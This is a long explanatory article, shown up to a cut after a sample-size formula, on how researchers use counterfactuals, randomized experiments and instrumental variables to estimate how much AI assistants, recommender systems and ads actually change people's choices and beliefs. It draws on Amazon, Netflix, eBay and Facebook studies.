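# Measuring how much AI assistants change what people decide and believe

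## What it means for an assistant to change a decision

A person asks a chatbot which phone to buy and then buys the phone it named. An observer cannot tell from the purchase alone whether the suggestion had any effect. The buyer may have settled on that phone weeks earlier and asked only for reassurance. Or the buyer may have had no preference, and would have bought a different phone if the chatbot had named one.

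People often do what an AI assistant (a conversational program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude) suggests, but some of them would have done it anyway. This complicates any attempt to measure how much assistants change what people buy or believe. Economists and statisticians faced the same problem long before chatbots existed, in studies of job training, military service and vaccines, and developed methods to deal with it. Researchers later applied those methods to online shopping recommendations.

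An assistant's effect on a decision or belief is the difference from the counterfactual, which is what the same person would have done or believed without the assistant, or with a different one. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause, so a claim about a chatbot's effect is incomplete without a stated alternative. For the phone buyer, the alternative might be no advice, a web search or a rival chatbot. The measured effect can depend on the alternative because the systems can recommend different phones. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, report that ChatGPT picked the iPhone 17 Pro Max for a question about the best phone camera, while Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, named the Oppo Find X9 Ultra. The recommended products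 also often changed when they sent the same system the same question again.

Many published figures include no comparison with what people would have done without the assistant. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 23 percent of US consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. That is the share who used AI while shopping, and it doesn't measure how many of them bought something different as a result. A naive rate, which is the share of choices that followed a suggestion, has the same weakness. The error can be large, since Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, estimated that at least 75 percent of the recommendation clicks they studied on Amazon would probably have happened anyway.

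### Two potential outcomes for each person

Statisticians express the counterfactual by giving each person two potential outcomes, Y(1) if they get the chatbot's advice and Y(0) if they don't. Here, each outcome is 1 if the person buys the named phone and 0 if not. The effect of the advice on that person is Y(1) − Y(0).

Suppose 100 people ask about phones and the chatbot names the same model to all of them. An all-knowing observer might sort them like this:

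| What the person would do | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the named phone with or without the advice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| Buy it only with the advice | 0 | 1 | +1 | 20 |
| Buy it only without the advice | 1 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| Buy something else either way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Of the 100 people who ask, 60 buy the phone, so the naive rate is 60 percent. Without the advice, 45 would have bought it, so the average effect is 15 percentage points, a quarter of the naive rate. That average is a net figure. The advice changed 25 decisions, 20 toward the phone and 5 away from it. Holland warned more generally that when effects vary a lot between people, the average may be irrelevant to any particular person, however carefully researchers estimate it.

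No real observer has this table, because each buyer either gets the advice or does not, and the other outcome is never observed. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Repeating a test sometimes gets around it. A person who flicks a light switch on and off can be fairly confident of what the switch does, because earlier trials do not change how the bulb responds. But a shopper remembers a recommendation, so asking them to choose again without it does not show what they would have chosen if they had never read it.

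### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Comparing people who asked the chatbot with people who did not is an obvious substitute, but it mixes the effect of the advice with differences that existed beforehand. Suppose 60 percent of the people who asked bought the phone, against 30 percent of those who did not ask. Suppose also that 45 percent of those who asked would have bought it without advice, perhaps because they were already shopping for one. Then 15 points of the 30-point gap come from the advice, and the other 15 come from the earlier difference between the groups.

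Interest in buying a phone is a confounder here because it affects both exposure to the assistant and the outcome. Similar confounders appear in real chatbot data. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, linked volunteers' web browsing to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many brand mentions in those conversations were incidental references to something the person already used, such as a Netflix download. Visits to the named brand's website were already rising in the days before the chatbot mentioned it, so the mention cannot have caused that earlier rise.

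Researchers can adjust for confounders they have measured, for example by comparing users and non-users of the same age with the same shopping history. This works only if the data include every important confounder. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016), in *Split-Door Criterion*, give advertising, media coverage and seasonal demand as examples of things that could affect interest in both a product and its recommendations without appearing in a researcher's records.

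A well-known test from labor economics, described in *Labour by Design* (Hull, Kolesár and Walters, 2022), shows how badly statistical adjustment can go. Robert LaLonde took a job training program that had admitted people at random, so its true effect on earnings was known. He then replaced the program's control group with people from general surveys and applied the best statistical corrections of the day. The corrected estimates varied widely and failed to reproduce the experimental result, and standard checks did little to show which came closest.

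### Random assignment

Random assignment solves the problem by cutting the link between exposure and everything else about the person. If a coin flip decides who gets the chatbot's advice, then keen buyers land in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and so do people with any other trait, measured or not. The group without advice then shows what the group with advice would have done, on average, had it gone without. In symbols:

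average Y with advice − average Y without advice = average of Y(1) − Y(0)

The left side contains only things a researcher can observe, and the right side is the average effect in the whole group. The researcher still does not learn the effect on any individual, so cannot say which of the 60 buyers would have bought the phone anyway.

Randomization has a practical limit when people choose their own exposure. An experimenter can randomly offer people a conversation with a chatbot, but some will ignore the offer and others will use a chatbot without being invited. This means that only the offer is randomized, although the experimenter wants to know the effect of the conversation.

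### Instruments and the Wald ratio

An instrument is a variable that changes people's exposure and affects the outcome only through that exposure. A random invitation can serve as an instrument, and so can a natural experiment, which is an event outside the researcher's control that changes people's exposure in a way unrelated to their prior inclinations.

The textbook case is the Vietnam-era draft lottery. Joshua Angrist wanted to know how military service affected later earnings, but men who served differed in many ways from men who did not. The lottery made only some men eligible for the draft. As Hull and colleagues explain, eligibility raised the share who served by only about 15 percentage points, because some men volunteered anyway and others got deferrals or failed the screening tests. Angrist divided the difference in earnings between eligible and ineligible men by the difference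 in their rates of service, and found that service reduced earnings by about 15 percent.

The Wald ratio is the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on exposure. It measures a causal effect if four conditions hold.

- The instrument must change exposure. The size of the change is the first stage, and researchers can check it directly.
- The instrument must be independent of confounders. A properly run lottery guarantees this. With a natural experiment, researchers have to argue for it.
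- The exclusion restriction must hold, meaning that the instrument affects the outcome only through the exposure being studied. A man who left the country to escape the draft might have earned less later for that reason alone, which would break the restriction even though the lottery was fair.
- Monotonicity must hold, meaning that the instrument pushes nobody's exposure in the opposite direction. For the draft, this rules out men who would serve if ineligible but refuse if eligible.

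In an invented example, researchers pick people at random and invite half of them to discuss a policy with a chatbot. Of those invited, 80 percent have the discussion, as do 30 percent of those not invited. Everyone then rates the policy on a 100-point scale, and the invited group's average is 2 points higher.

The 2 points are the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a condition whether or not the person was actually exposed. Random assignment alone is enough to justify it. Estimating the effect of the conversation itself requires dividing people into types. Thirty percent talk to the chatbot even without an invitation, and economists call them always-takers. Another 20 percent, called never-takers, do not talk to it even when invited. If monotonicity holds, the remaining 50 percent are compliers, who talk to the chatbot only if invited.

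The invitation changes nothing about the exposure of always-takers and never-takers, so under the exclusion restriction it cannot change their attitudes. The whole 2-point difference has to come from the compliers. If c is the average effect on them, then:

2 = (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.5 × c), so c = 2 / 0.5 = 4 points

This is the complier average effect, often called the local average treatment effect (LATE) or the complier average causal effect (CACE). Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved that the Wald ratio measures it even when the effect varies from person to person.

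Comparing people who had the discussion with people who did not, regardless of who was invited, would lose the benefit of randomization. People who seek out a chatbot unprompted may have held different views of the policy from the start, and that difference would be included in the estimated effect of the discussion.

### Whom the 4 points describe

The figure applies to people whose behavior the invitation changed. It does not describe the 30 percent who would have used the chatbot anyway (always-takers), probably including its most enthusiastic users, because the study has no data on them without it. Nor does it describe the 20 percent who stayed away even when invited (never-takers). The average effect of the conversation on everyone would be 2 + 0.3a + 0.2n, where a and n are the unknown effects on always-takers and never-takers. If both are zero, the overall average is 2 points. If always-takers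 would move by 10 points and never-takers by none, it is 5.

Researchers also cannot identify the individual compliers. Of every eight invited people who had the discussion, five are compliers and three are always-takers, and the two groups look the same in the data.

Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, works through a real study with the same structure. Researchers sent randomly chosen doctors a letter encouraging them to give flu vaccinations. The letter raised the vaccination rate by 11.9 percentage points and lowered flu-related hospital visits by 1.5 points. Dividing the second effect by the first implies that vaccination reduced visits by about 12.5 points among compliers, the patients who got vaccinated because of the letter. The standard error is 9 points, so the data are also compatible with no effect. Compliers made up only about 12 percent of patients. For the whole population,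 the same data and assumptions show only that the vaccine's average effect was between a 24-point fall in hospital visits and a 64-point rise.

Some prominent economists and statisticians doubt that the complier effect is useful. Imbens quotes Angus Deaton's complaint, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE," and Judea Pearl's question whether researchers study compliers out of real interest or because the mathematics allows nothing else. Imbens concedes much of this. An instrument is a second-best tool for when there was no clean experiment, and compliers are the only group whose average effect it can estimate. Hull and colleagues add that compliers are often the people a policy would reach. The 4-point effect would help a company decide whether to send more of the same invitations, but it would be much less useful to a regulator worried about people who already talk to a chatbot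 every day. An outage that cuts off those daily users would be an instrument with different compliers, so it could give a different answer without either study being wrong.

The ratio also depends heavily on conditions that data cannot fully confirm. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes the exclusion restriction as a strong assumption that researchers must defend case by case. In the invented study, the invitation mentions the policy, and some recipients might read a news article about it without opening the chatbot. Suppose this reading raises the invited group's average rating by half a point. Then only 1.5 of the 2 points come from conversations, and the true complier effect is 3, while the ratio still gives 4. The error is larger when the first stage is weak. If the invitation had raised chatbot use by 10 percentage points instead of 50, the same half-point effect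 would have added 5 points to the estimate.

Monotonicity can also fail. Imbens and Angrist give the example of two officials who screen applicants for a social program. Which official an applicant happens to meet could serve as an instrument, because one official admits more people overall. But if the officials weigh several criteria differently, the stricter one will admit some applicants whom the lenient one would reject. The effects on these applicants offset the effects on those whom only the lenient official would admit, so the difference in outcomes can be zero or negative even when the program helps everybody. An invitation to use a chatbot could violate monotonicity in a similar way if it irritates some people into avoiding one they would otherwise have used, although a few such people would bias the estimate only slightly.

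### What counts as a change

This leaves open what Y should be. The phone buyer might come to believe that the phone is the best one, form an intention to buy it, or actually buy it. The change might last or be gone by the following week. Studies of AI influence differ in which of these outcomes they measure, and a result for one does not automatically apply to the others.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured several of these in the same people. AI models tried to persuade UK adults to support and sign real petitions, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Participants rated their support for the petition, which is a stated belief, and then said whether they wished to sign it, which is an intention. Those who said yes could go to a separate website and enter their name and email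 address. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they finished every step.

In the second experiment, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points and support by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other, neither distinguishable from zero. With so few conditions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. But the effects may also have diverged because attitudes moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did. A study that asked only about beliefs would have largely missed the effect on existing supporters.

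Persuasion can still change both what people believe and what they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI changed attitudes more than human persuaders did, and that this advantage extended to real donations when the AI competed with a professional canvassing firm.

The act a study records may be only a step toward a decision. Iannelli and Ai could see searches and visits to product pages but not purchases, so they could tell that a person had looked for a phone but not whether anyone had bought it.

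To find out whether a change lasts, researchers have to measure both groups at least once more, later on. Hull and colleagues describe a Canadian experiment that offered temporary earnings subsidies to randomly chosen welfare recipients. The effects peaked in the second year after assignment and then faded, with no long-run change in wages or welfare use. Researchers who surveyed participants only once would have concluded that the subsidies worked or that they had no effect, depending on whether they did so in the second year or much later.

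The size of a change is also weak evidence of how it came about. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect, while manipulation deceives them or bypasses their reasoning. Either could produce the 4-point shift in the invented study, so telling them apart requires evidence about the conversation.

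## Amazon's browsing logs and the clicks that would have happened anyway

Online shops keep detailed records of how people move from page to page, and researchers could use them to estimate how often people who clicked on a suggested product would have visited it anyway. Sharma and colleagues studied Amazon from outside the company, using browsing records from people who had installed the Bing Toolbar, an add-on for Internet Explorer, and agreed to share their history. The records covered 2.1 million users and 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million products from September 2013 to May 2014.

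Amazon's web addresses contained a code that showed how a visitor had reached each page. The researchers used it to separate visits that came through a recommendation from direct visits, which came from searching or ordinary browsing. They couldn't identify purchases because those pages were encrypted, so they could study whether recommendations led people to look at products, but not whether anyone bought something different.

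About 30 percent of the product page visits came through recommendation links, and for shoes and clothing the share was over half. Earlier analysts had used figures like these to credit recommenders with roughly 10 to 30 percent of a site's activity and revenue. All of these are naive rates, because they include clicks that would have happened anyway.

### Correlated demand

Suppose a shopper comes to Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a hat recommended on the gloves' page. If we simply count clicks, we credit the recommender with the visit to the hat's page. But people who want gloves often want other winter clothes too, and this shopper might have searched for a hat even if the link had not been there.

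Sharma and colleagues call this problem correlated demand. People interested in a product tend to be interested in the products recommended beside it too, and this is a confounder. The links in the study appeared under the heading "Customers who bought this also bought," and Amazon chose them because the same customers had bought both items, so the correlation was built in. A system that is good at predicting what people already want will get many clicks that it did not cause.

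Sudden publicity seems to offer a way around the problem. In *Is Oprah Contagious?*, Carmi, Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan (2010) tracked books featured on Oprah Winfrey's television show or in the New York Times book review between 2006 and 2008. A review sends many people to a book's Amazon page for reasons unrelated to Amazon's links. If books linked from that page then sell better, the links may be the cause. After Jenny McCarthy discussed *Louder Than Words* on the show in September 2007, demand for it rose by nearly 9,000 percent. Across all the reviews, a demand measure based on Amazon's sales ranks rose by an average of 660 percent for books one link away from the reviewed book, 50 percent for those two links away and 13 percent for those three links away.

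But publicity can also raise interest in the linked books directly. *The Power of Product Recommendation Networks*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports an estimated 16-fold rise in sales for one of the books linked to *Louder Than Words*. McCarthy had also written that book, so viewers who liked the interview could have looked it up without Amazon's recommendation.

Carmi and colleagues knew about this problem and reported that about one link in five led to another book by the same author. They tried to correct for it by pairing each linked book with an unlinked one that had been about equally likely to be linked to the reviewed book, based on its author, category, price, binding, customer rating and past sales rank. They then compared how demand for the two changed after the review. Demand still rose more for the linked books, up to about three links away.

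However, this kind of matching can only account for similarities that appear in the data. Another neighbor, *Ten Things Every Child with Autism Wishes You Knew*, rose about six-fold. McCarthy's book is about raising an autistic son, so the interview itself could have sent viewers looking for books on autism. A matched book with the same price and binding might not have attracted those viewers.

### Caused clicks and convenience clicks

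Sharma and colleagues approached the same difficulty differently, by looking for products whose traffic suddenly surged while direct visits to the recommended products stayed steady. If a television appearance had made people more interested in hats, more of them would have searched for hats, and direct visits would have risen.

To see why this works, let v be the number of visits to the gloves' page on a given day. Some of these visits, v′, come from people who might have gone on to view the hat even without the link. Let σ be the rate at which those visits lead to a view of the hat. Among the remaining visitors, a fraction ρ click on the hat because the link is there. The total number of recommendation clicks, r, is then:

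r = ρ(v − v′) + σv′

The first term counts the clicks that the recommendation caused. The second counts what the researchers call convenience clicks, where the link is an easier route to a page the shopper would have reached anyway. A convenience click may save the shopper time, but it does not change which products they see.

Nobody can observe v′, so the clicks on any one day do not reveal ρ. But if interest in the hat stays the same while visits to the gloves jump, v′ stays the same too, and it drops out when the researcher subtracts one day from the next:

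change in r = ρ × change in v, so ρ = change in r / change in v

This is a Wald ratio, with the surge as the instrument and a view of the gloves' page as the exposure. Steady direct visits to the hat's page support the exclusion restriction, because they suggest that the surge did not raise interest in hats except through views of the gloves' page.

In an invented example, the gloves' page usually gets 20 visits a day, which produce 2.4 clicks on recommendations, a naive click rate of 12 percent. One day the page gets 200 extra visits but only 6 extra clicks, so the causal click rate is 6 / 200, or 3 percent. At that rate, the 20 visits on an ordinary day would produce 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 clicks. Recommendations therefore caused at most 0.6 of the usual 2.4 clicks, or 25 percent, and at least 1.8 would have happened anyway. The 25 percent is a maximum because the calculation assumes that none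 of the 20 ordinary visitors would have found the recommended products without the links.

### How steady is steady enough

The researchers counted a surge only if a product's visits in one day were at least five times its median, five times the previous day's figure and five times the average of the previous week. At least ten different people had to visit, and the product needed some traffic on most days before and after. They found 4,774 surges that met these rules, affecting 4,126 products. Most surges brought fewer than 100 visits and many led to no recommendation clicks, so the researchers had to combine many products to get a usable estimate.

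They then had to decide how much direct visits to a recommended product could vary before they threw the case out. Their rule compares the highest and lowest daily direct visits, over the week up to and including the surge, with the size of the surge:

highest − lowest ≤ (1 − β) × jump in visits to the first product

If β is 1, direct traffic must be perfectly constant, and if β is 0, it can swing by as much as the surge itself. The researchers chose 0.7, which kept 4,314 surges, about 90 percent of the total.

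For the invented gloves, with a jump of 200, this rule lets direct visits to the hat vary by up to 60. That is lenient when the estimate depends on 6 extra clicks. In the surges the researchers inspected by hand, direct visits typically varied much less than the rule allowed. Any correlated demand the rule missed would probably have added convenience clicks to the surge, making the causal rate look too high and the share of clicks that would have happened anyway look too low.

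A stricter threshold would leave mostly products that few people visit, because those are the ones with almost constant direct traffic. Links to them attract few clicks from anyone, so using only those products would lower the estimated rate for a reason unrelated to causation. The estimated rate was about 4 percent with β at 0 and close to 3 percent at 0.7, so the naive figure was too high at either setting.

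### A quarter of the clicks

Sharma and colleagues estimated a causal click rate near 3 percent, which means that recommendations caused only about a quarter of the clicks on them. The naive click rate was higher than the causal rate across the most popular product categories. For e-books and toys, the naive rate was more than 15 percent, while the causal rate was around 5 percent or lower. If the same fraction held for all recommendation traffic on Amazon, recommendations would account for roughly 8 percent of page visits instead of 30 percent.

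A randomized trial on another site gave a similar figure. Belluf, Xavier and Giglio (2012), in *Case study on the business value impact of personalized recommendations*, tested recommendations on a Latin American shopping website. According to Sharma and colleagues, the trial randomly assigned 600,000 users to see recommendations or not for a month, and recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9 percent. If recommendations cause 8 of every 100 Amazon visits, then adding them raises visits from 92 to 100, an increase of just under 9 percent, which is at the top of the trial's range. The agreement is encouraging but only a rough check, because the two sites differed and the 8 percent comes from applying a fraction estimated for one type of link, on products with surges, to every recommendation on Amazon.

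The estimate also depends on surge visitors behaving like ordinary ones, because the 3 percent rate comes from people who arrived during a surge but is applied to people who visited on normal days. If surge visitors came for a one-day bargain and ignored everything else on the page, 3 percent would be too low for ordinary visitors, and recommendations could have caused more than a quarter of the usual clicks.

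The researchers looked for signs of this. Websites that advertise deals supplied about 3 percent of visits to surging e-books, and removing those visits changed little. Price histories for 30 products showed no noticeable drop on the day of the surge. Leaving out the weeks from mid-November to the end of December made no significant difference either. But the surging products were more popular than average, e-books were overrepresented, and more of the visitors than usual had a strong interest in the product's category. The researchers could not correct for all of these differences with the data they had.

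The method estimates the effect of one product page's recommendation links while the rest of Amazon stays the same. If Amazon dropped recommendations everywhere, shoppers would probably get used to searching more, so the researchers expect the effect of the whole system to be smaller than their estimate.

### The split-door criterion

Large surges in Amazon's traffic are rare. In a second analysis of the same records, Sharma and colleagues developed a method, called the split-door criterion, that could also use the smaller ups and downs that make up most of the variation. It applies when a researcher can split an outcome into a part the cause might affect and a part it does not directly affect. Visits to the hat's page split into referred visits, which come through the link on the gloves' page, and direct visits, which come by any other route.

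The researchers divided the data into 15-day periods and did the following for each pair of products:

1. They tested whether daily visits to the first product were statistically independent of direct visits to the recommended one.
2. If the two moved together, they discarded that period, because shared demand might be driving both.
3. If the two appeared independent, they treated the click rate in that period as causal, and then averaged the rates over all such periods.

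A simple linear version shows the reasoning. Let u be demand for the hat, which nobody observes directly:

visits to gloves = γ₁u + other causes

referred visits to hat = ρ × (visits to gloves) + γ₂u + noise

direct visits to hat = γ₃u + noise

If the other causes and the noise are unrelated to u and to each other, the covariance between visits to the gloves and direct visits to the hat is γ₁ × γ₃ × (variance of u). If this covariance is zero and demand for the hat affects direct visits (γ₃ ≠ 0), then either γ₁ is zero or u did not vary. In both cases, changes in demand for the hat cannot have made glove visits and hat clicks rise together.

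The argument works only if every confounder affects direct visits as well as referred ones, an assumption the researchers call connectedness. They defend it for Amazon by pointing out that shoppers can easily search for a product, so interest in it is unlikely to show up only in recommendation clicks. But they cannot confirm this from the data. Leisurely holiday browsing could break the assumption if it brought more people to the gloves' page and made them more likely to click on links, but didn't lead anyone to search for hats. With such a hidden factor, the bias in the linear model is c₁ × c₂, where c₁ is the factor's effect on visits to the first product and c₂ is its effect on recommendation clicks (with visits and the factor both measured in standard deviations). If the problem affects only half of the periods, the average bias is half as large.

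The researchers also assume that independence in the data means there are no shared causes. In principle, a shared cause could have opposite effects that cancel out exactly. This is unlikely for gloves and hats, since cold weather raises interest in both.

In practice, 15 days of data may be too few to reveal a correlation that exists. Small p-values are evidence of a relationship, and the researchers wanted periods without one, so they kept only those with a p-value above 0.95. Just over 7,000 of about 114,000 candidate periods passed. Lowering the cutoff to 0.80 gave more than 20,000, but the researchers estimated that about one in five of these could be invalid.

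At the stricter cutoff, the causal click rate was 2.6 percent, with an error range of 2.0 to 2.7 percent, compared with a naive rate of 9.6 percent. Nearly three quarters of the clicks would probably have happened without recommendations, with the share ranging from 50 to 80 percent across product categories. The method covered more than 5,000 products, with nearly the same mix of categories as all the products the researchers considered. This weakens the objection that the earlier result held only for products with surges. But the two analyses are not independent, because both used the same users' visits to the same site.

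The split-door estimate of 2.6 percent may itself be too high, because it divides total clicks by total visits within each period. If a few people who already want a hat visit the gloves' page every day and click through to the hat, those convenience clicks stay in the total even though they do not vary with traffic. The surge method removes any such steady flow because it divides a change in clicks by a change in visits.

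### From page views to purchases

Even when a click would have happened anyway, the recommendation may change what the shopper buys, for example by showing them the product sooner. To measure effects on sales, researchers have hidden recommendations from randomly chosen shoppers and compared what they bought with what other shoppers bought.

Kumar and Hosanagar (2018), in *Measuring the Value of Recommendation Links on Product Demand*, compared visitors to a mid-sized US fashion retailer's website who saw four similar products on each product's page with visitors who saw none. Recommendations raised the average number of daily views per product by 7.5 percent. Sales per view of a product's page fell 1.9 percent for that product and rose 9 percent for the recommended alternatives. Total sales of a product and its recommended alternatives rose 11 percent.

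The fall of 1.9 percent shows why counting purchases of recommended items is misleading. Some shoppers who bought a recommended top would otherwise have bought the one they were already looking at, so the recommendation changed their decision but brought the retailer little extra revenue. The University of Florida's *How helpful are product recommendations, really?* (2018) contrasts the 11 percent with a consulting firm's claim that recommendations generate 35 percent of Amazon's sales. An 11 percent increase means recommendations were responsible for about 10 percent of the resulting sales (11 out of 111). The 35 percent came without a comparison group, but because the retailers are different, this result does not show how far off it is.

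Page views are also an unreliable guide to sales. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of cosmetics and clothing in which recommendations raised both views and sales among people shopping on phones, but only views among people shopping on computers.

Wan, Kumar and Li (2023), in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, measured what recommendations replace by hiding them from randomly chosen visitors to a US retailer's website. They used the random assignment as an instrument for how many recommended pages people viewed. Each additional view of a recommended product replaced 0.65 views of category pages and 0.12 views of search pages. This is direct evidence that people without recommendations use other tools to look for products.

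But a recommendation can still affect what shoppers buy, even if they would have searched without it. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, visitors who saw recommendations were more likely to buy, and they bought products that were cheaper and better matched to their tastes. The instrument may violate the exclusion restriction, because the recommendations showed prices and pictures that could have influenced visitors who never clicked on one. The researchers ran further tests and concluded that this additional information did not explain the benefits.

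### Recommendations tailored to each person

Amazon's links were the same for everyone who looked at a given product. Many newer systems choose recommendations for each user, which makes it harder to tell whether a recommendation changed what someone chose or only predicted it. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that Netflix uses to estimate how much people would have watched without a particular title. Raw views are not enough for this because they reflect both a show's appeal and how prominently Netflix displayed it.

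Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated the influence of Netflix's recommendations with a statistical model of what about 2 million US users watched over 35 days. Netflix employed most of these researchers. They compared the chance that a person would watch a title that Netflix had picked for them and recommended with the chance that an average person would watch it without a recommendation. They divided the difference into three parts:

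| Source of the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| The people Netflix picked were already more likely to watch the title | 51.3% |
| A recommendation makes even an average person more likely to watch | 6.8% |
| A recommendation has a larger effect on the people Netflix picked | 41.9% |

By this estimate, about half of the difference would exist without any recommendation. Recommendations therefore have a larger role here than in the Amazon studies, though the figures measure different things and aren't directly comparable. The 41.9 percent also shows that a system can be good at predicting what people like and still change what they do. Netflix picked people who were inclined to watch a title, and many of them would not have watched it that day without the recommendation.

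But many of those people would have watched something else. The model predicts that random recommendations would reduce the number of people watching anything on a given day by only 16 percent. Recommending the most popular titles to everyone would reduce it by 12 percent, and going back to the type of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier by 4 percent. A recommender can therefore have a large effect on which title people choose and a much smaller effect on whether they watch at all.

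These figures assume that Netflix's choice of recommendations is as good as random once the model accounts for the data the system had about each user and title. Zielnicki and colleagues tested the model against a five-week experiment in which Netflix randomly showed some kinds of titles more often and others less often, with about 1 million users in each of eight groups. They checked what viewers did instead when Netflix showed them a title less often, and the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of modest changes, but weaker evidence about the effects of replacing the whole system, which the experiment did not test.

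The Netflix scenarios and some large experiments elsewhere all keep some form of recommendation. In one test, the furniture retailer Wayfair showed personalized recommendations to 95 percent of customers and a list based on popularity to the other 5 percent, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems*. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, ran an experiment on about 555,800 customers of the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba, in which the homepage recommendations for a test group could not use personal data. Both experiments measure the effect of personalization, but they cannot show how many purchases would have happened with no recommendations.

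Even a randomized experiment can be hard to interpret if the system learns from the participants. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's attempt to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave randomly chosen users a higher chance of seeing videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. In this group, late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use rose by 2.18 percent.

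Use stayed higher for weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos. Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underestimated in some users, and that the recommender then showed those users more celebrity content. Comparing the two groups still gives a valid estimate of the campaign's total effect. But that total includes both the effect of the reminders and the effect of the later changes in recommendations, and random assignment alone cannot separate them.

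## Advertising and television studies that tested these methods

Sharma and colleagues had no randomized trial of Amazon's links to compare with their estimates. Researchers can judge a method more easily when they can apply it to the same people as a randomized experiment and check whether the results agree, as LaLonde did for job training. Online advertising suits this test because a platform can withhold a campaign from a random share of its users. Researchers can rarely randomize which news channels a town receives, so the best-known studies of television and voting rely on natural experiments and indirect checks.

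### Search ads at eBay

When someone searches for "eBay shoes", eBay can pay for a link at the top of the results page, even though a free link to eBay often appears just below it. Someone who types the company's name was probably going there anyway, and may click the ad only because it is convenient.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports large field experiments in which eBay stopped buying some search ads and kept buying others. The returns from the ads were a fraction of non-experimental estimates. Ads shown to people who searched for eBay by name had no measurable short-term benefit.

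Ads on other searches, such as "shoes" alone, led new and infrequent customers to buy more. But most of the money went on clicks from frequent customers, whose purchases the ads did not affect, so the average return was negative. Counting clicks therefore gives the most weight to the people the ads influenced least.

### Statistical adjustment at Facebook

The eBay experiments show how wrong a simple count can be. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used ad experiments on Facebook to test whether better statistical methods could correct the error.

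In these experiments, Facebook randomly divides the people an advertiser wants to reach into a test group, who can see the ads, and a control group, who cannot. Comparing the two groups gives a randomized estimate of the ads' effect. Some people in the test group never see the ads, for example because another advertiser outbids the campaign. The researchers then ignored the control group, since an ordinary campaign would not have one, and compared people in the test group who saw the ads with those who did not, adjusting for differences between them.

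Across 15 US experiments, Gordon and colleagues found that the adjusted comparisons overestimated the ads' effects. In half of the experiments, every method's estimate of the percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three.

Fifteen experiments might be unrepresentative, and the adjustments might have needed more data. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer repeated the test in *Close Enough?* (2022) on 663 experiments from November 2019 to March 2020. The median experiment had 7.3 million users. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how likely the person was to respond to an ad.

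They tried two methods. Matching estimates each person's chance of seeing the ad and compares exposed and unexposed people with similar chances. Double machine learning predicts both exposure and purchases from the data, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are related. Both work only if the data include every important confounder.

The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which the ads increased an outcome.

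| Outcome | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Suppose people who saw a campaign made 105 purchases, and the campaign had the median lift for purchases in every column. The experiment would show that the ads caused 5 of those purchases and that the other 100 would have happened anyway. Double machine learning would estimate that the ads caused about 20, and matching would estimate about 41.

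Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Each time Facebook can show someone an ad, it runs an auction that takes into account the advertiser's bid and a constantly updated prediction of how the person will respond. The ads therefore go disproportionately to people likely to buy. Platforms typically do not keep the details of each auction, so an analyst cannot reconstruct why one person saw the ad and another didn't.

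Gordon and colleagues report that one observational method matched the results of a randomized experiment. Tunuguntla, who invented the method, had detailed records of each auction from a bidding system built for the purpose. Adjustment can therefore work when researchers know what determined exposure. Exposure to a chatbot usually depends on the user's reasons for asking, which are harder to record than a bid.

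The errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at a broad audience than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. The figures come only from advertisers who chose to run experiments, so they may not apply to others.

### Why small effects need huge samples

A randomized experiment can avoid bias and still be too small to give a useful answer. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analyzed 25 large experiments with US retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide. At that width, a campaign with an estimated return of 40 percent might have returned anything from a 10 percent loss to a 90 percent gain.

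The reason is that people's spending varies enormously. In these experiments, the standard deviation of individual sales was often ten times the average. A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each of two equal groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect:

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

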